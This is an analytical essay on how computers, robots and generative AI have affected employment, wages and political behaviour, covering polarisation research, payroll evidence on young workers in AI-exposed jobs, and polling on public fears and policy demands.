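### Computers and the middle of the wage scale

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. They expected computers to make people more productive in work that was not routine, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing people. They also expected computers to have little effect on a separate group of manual tasks, including cleaning and lorry driving.

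They tested the idea by matching a government handbook's ratings of the tasks in thousands of American occupations to employment data from 1960 to 1998. Work shifted away from routine tasks, and it shifted faster in industries that adopted computers faster. They estimated that this shift could explain about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates after 1970. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, such as the change in what secretaries did between 1970 and 1998.

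Routine tasks were most common in jobs with middling pay. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning studied the implications for Britain from the mid-1970s to the end of the 1990s in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (2007). They ranked occupations by their typical wage at the start of the period and tracked employment in each. Employment grew at the top, mainly among managers and professionals, and at the bottom, in low-paid services such as care and bar work. It shrank in the middle, among clerks and skilled factory workers. They calculated that this polarisation accounted for half of the growth in the gap between high earners and the median, and a third of the growth in the gap between the median and low earners.

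Low-paid jobs in Britain grew in number, but their wages fell further behind those of middle-paid jobs. Competition from displaced workers may have caused this. Because relative wages fell, rising demand can't be the whole reason low-paid jobs grew.

Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn dispute that US employment polarised. They sorted individual workers by hourly pay, whereas most earlier researchers had sorted occupations. They found that the share of workers on middle wages fell after 1973 only because the share on high wages rose. The share on low wages fell slightly. They attribute much of the apparent growth in low-paid occupations to changes in how the government classified jobs. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that the clerks and machinists who lost their work became high earners.

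### Robots, jobs and wage inequality

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied industrial robots, such as the arms that weld car bodies. They knew how many robots each industry used but not where the robots were, so they estimated each local area's exposure from the industries it already had. A car-making district scored high and a farming district low. An American industry might have bought robots because it was already in trouble, which would make the robots look more harmful than they were. To address this, they used how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe.

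In "Robots and Jobs" (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The fall in employment amounts to about 3.3 jobs per robot. Blue-collar workers without a degree lost the most.

These national figures depend partly on assumptions. Comparing districts shows only how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, and misses any gains shared by the whole country, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to allow for this, which roughly halved the effect. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across 17 rich countries and found that robots raised productivity without a clear fall in total employment, though less-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

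In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. Most factory workers stayed with their employer, often by changing tasks. Young people lost out, because factories hired fewer of them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that tasks lost to automation accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the change in wage differences between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. They divided the workforce into 500 groups by sex, education, age, ethnicity and birthplace. To measure each group's task losses, they estimated how much of its work had been routine tasks in industries where automation later cut labour's share of income. Groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth. They estimated that automation cut the real wages of men who had not finished high school by 8.8 percent.

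They infer automation partly from falls in labour's share of income, which is a weakness because declining unions or more powerful companies could also cause those falls. The result held when they controlled for both, and for imports. The 70 percent figure still looks like an upper limit, since union decline and automation often happened in the same factories at the same time.

### Exposure is not loss

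Most studies of AI begin by estimating which occupations it could affect. Researchers take a list of the tasks in each occupation and ask experts or an AI model which tasks AI could perform or speed up.

The large numbers in such estimates are easy to misread. For Latin America, Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite an estimate by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 percent of jobs. Only 2 to 5 percent are at serious risk of automation in the same estimate, while workers in another 8 to 14 percent could become more productive. Treating the first range as a forecast of job losses would exaggerate the risk roughly tenfold, and even the 2 to 5 percent are jobs that AI might automate.

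Exposure is still useful for sorting occupations into groups whose employment and pay researchers can then compare.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths.

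From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it would be wrong to say that AI destroyed 19 percent of these jobs.

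Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall. Employment at all ages rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job loss across the economy.

How people use AI in an occupation seems to matter more for employment than how much they use it. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to the model or use it for help with them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall similarly where they mostly use the model for help. The link between handing tasks over and falling employment weakened steadily with age, and workers over 40 did slightly better in occupations where AI mainly assists.

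Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge people have written down, which is mainly what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job. AI can also reduce the hiring of beginners even when it makes them more productive. In an earlier experiment in customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent and helped the least experienced workers most. But a company with a fixed number of calls to answer needs fewer people if each one answers more, and the easiest way to shrink a team is to stop replacing those who leave.

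### Jobs that employers never filled

The ADP shortfall arose because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations after 2022. Young workers already in those occupations lost or left their jobs less often than before, and the decline was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations.

France has a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have dropped more in occupations exposed to AI, while fewer contracts have ended. Employment at firms that use AI intensively is about what one would expect from other firms.

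In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American groups, estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the researchers attribute this gap of about 1.5 million to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. More than half of the gap therefore consists of jobs that were never added, and its size depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI.

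Far fewer people report losing a job to AI. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, and about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3 percent amounts to fewer than 40 respondents, who may not know why their employer let them go. Across the whole workforce, 3 percent would be roughly five million people over three and a half years, whereas American employers dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

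Layoffs may matter more in some places. In California, the economist Ben Hyman and colleagues found tentative evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) now uses unemployment insurance claims to follow such losses. But these claims miss most first-time jobseekers, the group that the ADP data suggest AI has affected most.

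### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic while borrowing was cheap, and now had reasons to stop. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026) noted that finance, insurance, information and business services had been losing jobs since late 2022 even though their output kept growing. Hardly any company could have replaced staff with generative AI by late 2022, so something else must have started the decline.

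Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations on workers aged 22 to 25. They compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then allowed for other differences between the occupations. The ranges below are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| What the comparison allows for | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth (percentage points) | Range |
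|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, while the jobs that shrank were office jobs. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on software companies and consultancies.

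Allowing for education changes the estimate substantially, and the change is hard to interpret. If the pandemic disrupted students' learning, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason unrelated to AI, then allowing for education removes a false effect and 9 points is the better estimate. If AI replaces exactly the knowledge that people acquire at university, allowing for education removes part of the real effect, and 18 points is better. With all three factors included, the data are also compatible with no effect.

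Over-hiring in technology explains only part of the shortfall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. The shortfall barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had boomed relative to other jobs before 2022, but by November 2022 it was back to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level. If the decline had only reversed the boom, it should have ended there, but it continued for another 17 or 18 points relative to other jobs. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks newer research on graduates' fields of study strengthens the case that AI played a part, but he doesn't rule out the technology slump as a cause.

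The timing makes it harder to attribute most of the shortfall to AI. Fifteen of the 19 points had appeared by July 2025, when AI systems were much less capable than they are now and fewer companies relied on them. Over the next eleven months, the gap widened no faster than before. Employers may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, which would be an effect of AI, though an unusual one. They may also have cited AI as a respectable reason for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

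### Why some researchers find little effect

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, examined whether the mix of occupations in the United States had changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release and found broad stability after 33 months, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Its October 2026 analysis still found no clear link between AI use and employment, EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reported.

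Yale's result conflicts less with the ADP results than it seems to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their hiring hardly changes the totals Yale examined.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, offer a more direct challenge because they studied young graduates. They used the monthly national survey behind the official American unemployment rate, up to August 2026, and compared June, July and August with the same months of earlier years, since graduates' unemployment always rises in summer. Young graduates' unemployment did not rise unusually in 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage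 points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

The unemployment rate would miss the loss to a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop. The ADP data are consistent with such moves, because young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI and their total employment fell by only about 2 percent. By Polanyi's standard, the move would still be a harm, though a much smaller one than unemployment. Nobody has yet shown how many graduates have made such a move because of AI.

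The shortfall may also be smaller nationally than at ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms with many exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against a large official survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Both figures cover the same years, though the survey stops before the most recent declines. The difference between the two sources is a good reason not to apply the 19 percent figure to all young Americans.

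### Has AI reduced pay?

In the ADP records, base salaries grew at similar rates regardless of AI exposure, for both young and older workers. Starting pay for young recruits also shows no clear link with AI. The records leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reach the opposite conclusion, that AI has lowered wages without changing employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations where people use Claude most than in the rest. The loss was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 percent for service workers, but they detected no loss for top earners. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about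 $4,800 each.

A loss of almost a quarter for service workers within two or three years is hard to believe, especially since service work mostly uses little AI. Pay for waiters, warehouse staff and others in low-exposure jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, so low-paid office workers would have fallen behind them even without AI. Averages for whole occupations also can't show whether individuals' pay fell or the mix of workers changed.

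The two studies can't both be right about how employers have adjusted. The payroll records are the better guide to base pay because they follow individual employees. If the records are right, AI has not yet had much effect on the wages of people who already have jobs. That could change, because employers rarely cut salaries outright and a shortage of openings may weaken people's bargaining position only gradually.

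### Clerks, graduates and beginners

Some of the work that AI threatens is routine office work, which computers had been reducing for decades. Bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists rank high on exposure to AI. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) projects that more than 70 percent of the jobs in American occupations that shrink over the next decade could be in the lower two-fifths of the wage scale, largely in office support, sales and transport. The forecast comes from McKinsey, a consultancy, and also covers other kinds of automation, but it does not suggest that well-paid workers will bear most of the loss.

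AI can now also do work that Autor, Levy and Murnane thought computers would leave to people, such as legal writing. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) argue in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* that AI therefore extends polarisation upwards into skilled work. They expect professionals to lose their premium for scarce expertise even if they keep their jobs, because clients will accept a cheap, good-enough machine-made substitute. The gains would go to the owners of AI systems and to a smaller group of people whose customers specifically want a human. So far, the flat salaries in the ADP data don't support this prediction about income.

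Employment data partly support it. White-collar employment has shrunk while other employment has grown. A September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* headline, listed on the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page, described the job market for Americans without degrees as one of the best in years. Earlier automation had mostly favored graduates.

But the link with AI is weaker among graduates than this suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell whether or not the occupation was highly exposed to AI. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and this split extended to workers up to the age of 30. Experience seems to protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates, perhaps because a clerk's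 job changes less over the years than a lawyer's.

That would hurt people who use office jobs to move up without a degree. In the Financial Times' *Will AI make it harder for non-graduates to climb the jobs ladder?*, a columnist recalls that economists made a similar argument about computers, which removed "middle rung" jobs in factories and offices. The columnist also questions predictions that AI will wipe out white-collar jobs, because workers' vulnerability depends on more than how exposed their tasks are to AI.

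So far, age and experience predict who has lost out better than education or pay does. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The German factories that installed robots had also protected their existing staff and taken on fewer young people. A senior accountant whose firm stops hiring trainees loses nothing at first and may earn more, so senior and junior people in the same profession can have opposite interests in AI.

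## How did earlier automation change votes and policy demands?

Robots and computers had taken over much factory and office work long before ChatGPT, so researchers can check how the people affected voted and what they asked for. In the United States, districts more exposed to robots moved towards Donald Trump. In Western Europe, people more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for nationalist parties of the radical right, such as the League in Italy and the National Front in France. Trump and these parties promised to restrict imports and immigration and said little about machines.

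### Robots and the 2016 American election

Trump won in 2016 by taking three industrial states, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than one percent of the vote. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether robots had made the difference. As in earlier research on robots and jobs, they estimated each area's exposure from its industries, using the number of robots each industry added between 2011 and 2015. They then used election results for 3,108 counties to compare exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016.

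In the simplest comparison, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with an extra 2 points for Trump. But more exposed areas also had less education and higher unemployment. When Frey and colleagues controlled for these differences, Chinese imports and each county's state, the figure fell to about 0.5 points. Unmeasured local problems might also have affected both robots and votes, so they recalculated exposure using each area's industries in 1980 and got an estimate of 1.3 points.

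Using the 1.3 figure, Frey and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won all three states, and the presidency, if exposure to robots had grown 95 percent less after 2011. This result is fragile. Clinton needed Pennsylvania, and in the calculation she wins it by 0.01 percent of the vote, or a few hundred ballots. With 75 percent less growth, Trump still wins. With the 0.5 figure, only Michigan switches to Clinton. They also tried an estimate based on how fast European industries adopted robots, but with every control included it was 6.8 points, plus or minus almost 12.

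Robots probably helped Trump, but nobody can say that they decided the election. County figures can't show whether displaced workers changed parties. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, found that turnout in federal elections between 2000 and 2016 fell in counties more exposed to robots. Trump's share could have risen partly because some former Democratic voters stayed at home.

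Turnout did not fall in counties that faced more competition from imports, although they lost a similar amount of income. Chugunova and colleagues used a survey experiment to study this difference, and they attribute it to different beliefs about how much government policy can help. This explanation is plausible, since candidates can promise to block imports but few people expect them to stop automation.

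### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used surveys of individual voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to their exposure to robots, because someone who lost factory work to a robot may now work in a shop. They therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the same region before robots spread, given their education and background. They then measured exposure by combining these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots.

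The method also covers people who never got a factory job. In Dolan (2022), *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig gave the example of young people who can't find the stable manufacturing work that someone like them might have had a generation earlier. They resemble the young Americans whom employers have not been hiring into AI-exposed office jobs.

According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked, someone more exposed to robots than three-quarters of the sample was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone more exposed than only one-quarter. That is a large effect, since average support for these parties was about 5 percent. In the north of France in 2002, the gap between more and less exposed people reached 6.5 points. These figures compare voters with one another, so they do not mean that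 robots added 3.5 points to the parties' national results. Exposure also raised support for the radical left, but by less.

The exposure measure is a prediction based partly on traits such as education, which also affect how people vote for other reasons. The link between exposure and voting remained when Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status and the effects of globalisation. That is reassuring, especially because automation may itself increase some of those attitudes, so controlling for them could hide part of its effect. Stanig still described a worker's vulnerability as "definitely tricky to assess" and considered automation one cause among several.

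Workers at risk from automation who turned to the radical right seem to have come largely from the mainstream right, although they are commonly described as former left-wing voters. Zhen Jie Im and colleagues found this pattern in 11 European countries, according to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation. Workers who already voted for conservative parties were politically closer to the radical right.

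Stanig suspects that the reaction took a right-wing form partly because unions had declined. Later figures for 15 Western European countries make this more plausible. Union membership fell in regions with more robots, mainly because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones. A car worker who moves to a warehouse job may still be angry about the change but no longer has a shop steward to complain to.

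### Keeping a job but losing status

Most British routine workers did not lose their jobs to computers. In surveys that followed the same people for years, most kept their routine jobs until they retired, about a quarter moved into other kinds of work, and only a small share became unemployed. Employers reduced these occupations mostly by hiring fewer people.

Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, argues that the workers who stayed in their jobs still had a political grievance because they could see their occupation shrinking and other groups overtaking them. In his account, this sense of relative decline, rather than poverty, drives support for conservative parties and especially right-wing populists.

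Kurer found that support for conservative and populist parties fell once people left routine work, even when they moved to something worse. He used repeated surveys of the same people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to compare those who stayed in routine work with those who left. People who leave may differ from the start, for instance by being better educated, so he made the groups more alike by giving more weight to people who made a move that was unusual for someone like them.

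That last finding is hard to explain by hardship alone, because people who moved down experienced more hardship. But the weighting can correct only for differences the surveys recorded. Fear of losing status is also hard to separate from fear of losing income later, since a shrinking occupation gives people reason for both.

Kurer's findings support Polanyi's view that people act as a class mainly over social standing and security. Kurer also suggests that traditional welfare policy may not be an effective remedy for right-wing populism. An unemployment benefit, for example, does nothing directly for someone who never becomes unemployed.

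Later work qualifies this picture without overturning it. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) used British data from 1991 to 2008 to test whether routine workers had also changed their basic political values. It found no significant shift towards authoritarian values, contrary to expectation. Perhaps the radical right won over people whose values had changed little. But Britain had no large radical-right party for most of those years, so the result may not apply to France or Italy.

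*Does economic hardship really explain populism?* discusses a review of 36 studies that attributes, as a rule of thumb, about a third of the recent rise in populism to economic hardship of all kinds. Automation alone presumably explains less.

### Did exposed workers ask for protection?

Someone can vote for the radical right without asking for protection from automation. To find out what people wanted from government, Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, used surveys of 64,639 people in 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. The surveys asked people how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the government should reduce differences in income. Thewissen and Rueda compared the answers with how routine each person's occupation was, from general managers (the least routine) to office clerks (the most routine).

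They expected routine workers to treat redistribution as insurance. A person who may lose a job to a computer has a reason to support benefits even while still paying for them. People with higher incomes have more to lose, so the risk should affect their views more, even if they generally like redistribution less.

The results had this pattern, but the effect was small. Moving from building work to operating a machine, roughly a typical difference in how routine jobs are, was associated with about 0.05 points more support for redistribution. The average answer was already 3.66. The effect was more than twice as strong among people with 1.75 times the average income as among those with half the average. Current or past union membership made over three times as much difference as the move to more routine work.

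Thewissen and Rueda checked whether routine workers simply had a different outlook on government, and found that routine work did not predict trust in the police or the legal system. This makes the insurance explanation more likely. But they could not assign people to occupations at random. The question also did not mention machines or job loss, so someone could agree with it for reasons unrelated to automation.

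They see a basis for an alliance between well-paid people in routine jobs and low-paid people in jobs that computers can't easily do. The first group would want insurance, and the second would gain immediately from redistribution. An effect of 0.05 points shows that such an alliance is possible, but someone would have to organise it.

In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) asked workers in Spain directly about technology. Most thought that new technology at work had been good on balance, and few wanted to slow it down. The worried minority wanted the government to slow it down but were not noticeably keener on compensation than other workers. Their demand matches Polanyi's argument about the pace of change.

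Americans seem more willing to restrict machines. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center poll in which 58 percent said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even when the machines are better and cheaper. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the question did not mention higher prices or lost investment.

### Does information change what people want?

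Perhaps people ask for so little because they don't know how great the risk is. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen survey respondents information about automation and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three experiments in which people saw evidence that automation was a greater threat to jobs than trade or immigration. The evidence neither increased support for policies that would prepare workers for new technology nor reduced opposition to globalisation, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people kept their views on trade and immigration in all three experiments.

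Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany. Most respondents saw digital technology as a major threat to employment in general, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Scientific information about the likely effects of automation calmed respondents, but it shifted the policies they wanted in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. Such shifts can cancel out, which is one reason average policy preferences can stay flat.

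Information about a person's own occupation may have more influence. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed the levels of taxes and government benefits the workers preferred. Workers who were more afraid of automation were also more likely to say they intended to join a union. This second result is only a correlation, since pro-union workers may also worry more about automation, and workers who intend to join a union may not do so.

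These experiments measure what people say a few minutes after reading something. A worker who watches a department shrink for ten years gets far more information, possibly from a union or party that also proposes a response. The lack of change in Zhang's experiments is therefore better evidence about the effect of short factual messages than about what years of organising could achieve.

### Blaming trade and immigration

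Factory workers, like today's graduates, can find it hard to tell why they are out of work. A factory may install robots because foreign competitors are cheaper, then close a few years later anyway. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*, summarising research by Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer, adds that parties find it difficult to campaign on automation because its effects are often slow and sometimes imperceptible. Populist parties offer the more tangible explanation that foreigners took the jobs.

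An American survey experiment gives more direct evidence of misplaced blame. Respondents who said that robots or foreign competition had displaced them were more likely than others to support nationalist policies. This difference disappeared when the experimenters told respondents what had caused a job loss, so some of the support for these policies seems to come from uncertainty about the cause. That is hard to reconcile with Zhang's results, unless people who have lost a job themselves pay closer attention to the reason.

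But workers who blame trade may be right, because competition from China did close many American and European factories. Many people also blame machines without an experimenter prompting them. In a 2014 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 35 percent of out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54 gave technology as a reason they weren't working, slightly more than the 32 percent who named jobs going overseas.

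The bigger difference between offshoring and automation may be what people think a politician can do about each. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, cite an experiment by Sophie Borwein and colleagues in which offshoring made people favour candidates who promised to protect workers, but automation did not. This fits the turnout figures from American counties. It also suggests that correcting people's mistakes about the cause of job losses would not be enough, because a voter who correctly blames automation may still not see what to vote for.

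Politicians have their own reasons to blame foreigners rather than machines for job losses. American factory owners, technicians and customers may object to limits on robots, while foreign workers can't vote in American elections. Frey and colleagues note that during the 2016 campaign, Trump promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs that machines had eliminated long before, but barely mentioned technology.

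When workers blame imports for jobs lost to automation, their demand for protection can lead to tariffs, which don't stop domestic producers from automating. Tariffs may even encourage automation, because a company that brings production home to avoid them has to pay domestic wages or buy machines. *The Robots Are Winning*, a 2026 commentary, reports that American manufacturers cut about 68,000 jobs in 2025, a year of steep tariff increases, while North American companies ordered 36,766 robots, more than the year before. One year's figures can't show what the tariffs caused, but they give no sign that tariffs brought back the lost jobs.

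Compensation also depended on whether workers lost their jobs to imports or to machines. In 1962 the United States began a programme of extra retraining and income support for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and it stopped considering new claims in 2022. Workers who lost their jobs to machines did not qualify, even if they had done the same job for the same pay in the same town.

### People who gained from computers

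Many more people gained from computers than this focus on the losers suggests. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll (2022) followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and matched them to data on their industries' computer equipment and software. When an industry became more digital, its workers with a moderate or high level of education earned more. They also became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government.

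Industries that invest in computers may be doing well for other reasons, which could also make their workers content. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll tried to separate this effect, and their results held. But people who lost their jobs may have left the industry, so comparing workers within industries tends to show the gains more fully than the losses.

If they are right, digitalisation created a large group of voters, ordinary office workers and professionals, who had little reason to join a countermovement. They resemble the trading classes in Polanyi's account. Rising turnout among these winners and falling turnout in the American counties with the most robots would also give politicians more reason to listen to satisfied voters.

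The early evidence on AI is mixed. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, found that AI adoption helped the Democrats in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections by improving local economies. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* links exposure to AI with support for the radical right in 26 European countries.

### How far did the response get?

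Earlier automation clearly caused harm, the first of the four steps toward protection. Some groups lost jobs and pay to robots and computers, and the workers Kurer studied felt they had lost standing even when they kept both.

Earlier automation only partly led to the second step, a grievance that people attribute to machines. Many unemployed people in 2014 named technology as a reason they were out of work. But the clearest political effect was that candidates and parties who talked about something else gained support, and some people appear to have stopped voting.

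Organised demand came only from particular unions and workplaces. Battiston and colleagues found that automation and AI do not feature prominently in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. The worried Spanish workers in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* wanted slower change, but they were a minority and no large party took up their demand.

Some workers won protection by bargaining. In 1960, dockers on the American West Coast agreed to let employers bring in new machinery. In return, the employers promised not to lay off regular dockers and paid $29 million over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The dockers had unusually strong workplace power because a strike could leave cargo stuck along the whole coast, and they used it before machines had replaced most of them. The contract covered only the dockers,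 not the clerks and assembly workers whom computers and robots later displaced.

Those workers could fall back on protections that mostly predated the machines, namely general unemployment insurance and, in many European countries, laws that made dismissal slow or expensive.

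## What do people who fear AI job loss want, and how do they vote?

Most Americans want their government to protect workers from AI, but hardly any name AI as the issue that decides their vote. Candidates of both parties talked about AI and jobs before the November 2026 congressional elections. But when voters could decide an AI question directly, it was nearly always about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems.

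### Who is afraid?

More people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than expect it to hurt their own prospects. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults how AI would affect the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and 64 percent expected fewer. That October, Pew asked 5,273 employed Americans about their own job opportunities, and 32 percent thought AI would leave them with fewer in the long run, while 6 percent expected more. Arntz and colleagues had found a similar gap in the United States and Germany.

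Both Pew surveys are two years old, and AI has become far more capable since. In August 2025 Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked 4,446 American adults about several possible dangers, and 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. People can be concerned about this without expecting to lose their own jobs, so the figure doesn't show that personal fear had doubled.

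A British poll suggests that younger workers worry more about AI. In the 2025 poll of 2,600 adults for the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, 51 percent were concerned about what AI would do to their job, compared with 62 percent of those aged 25 to 34. The question covered changes to a job as well as the loss of one, and the unions that paid for the poll have an interest in the result. In the European Union, a Eurobarometer survey from spring 2024 found that more than 60 percent of people viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84 percent wanted them managed carefully to protect privacy and keep their use transparent.

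Fear of AI job loss extends beyond well-paid office workers. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reports that 56 percent of Americans earning under $50,000 a year fear AI will replace jobs their families depend on. Because the figure covers only one income group, it doesn't show that poorer people are more afraid than richer ones. It also includes fears about the jobs of partners and parents. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night.

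In the payroll records, the clearest losses are among people in their early twenties starting office jobs. A truck driver approaching sixty who fears losing his job to AI is not in that group. Much of the fear therefore seems to be about losses people expect or have heard about rather than losses they have suffered, though they may be right about what is coming.

### What do they want from government?

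In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, 64 percent of the Americans surveyed thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

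About eight in ten respondents also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and help the economy grow. About half gave the same priority to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, so his main argument rests on one of the public's lower priorities. In the survey, 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI.

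Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed that protecting workers was important. But few people thought either party was better at handling AI, which gives voters who want protection from it little reason to switch parties.

Respondents also rated each aim separately, so they could ask for protected jobs, faster growth and safe AI without choosing among them. "Protecting workers" might mean retraining to one person, a tax on AI companies to another and less immigration to a third.

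Some polls do include a trade-off. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible. About 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. This is stronger evidence of what people want than a poll that only lists aims, but the question was about safety, and the trade-off was slower AI development in the country rather than a personal sacrifice. A harder question would be whether respondents would pay another $200 a year in tax to insure the wages of people whose jobs AI takes, or accept higher prices so that an insurance company kept its clerks.

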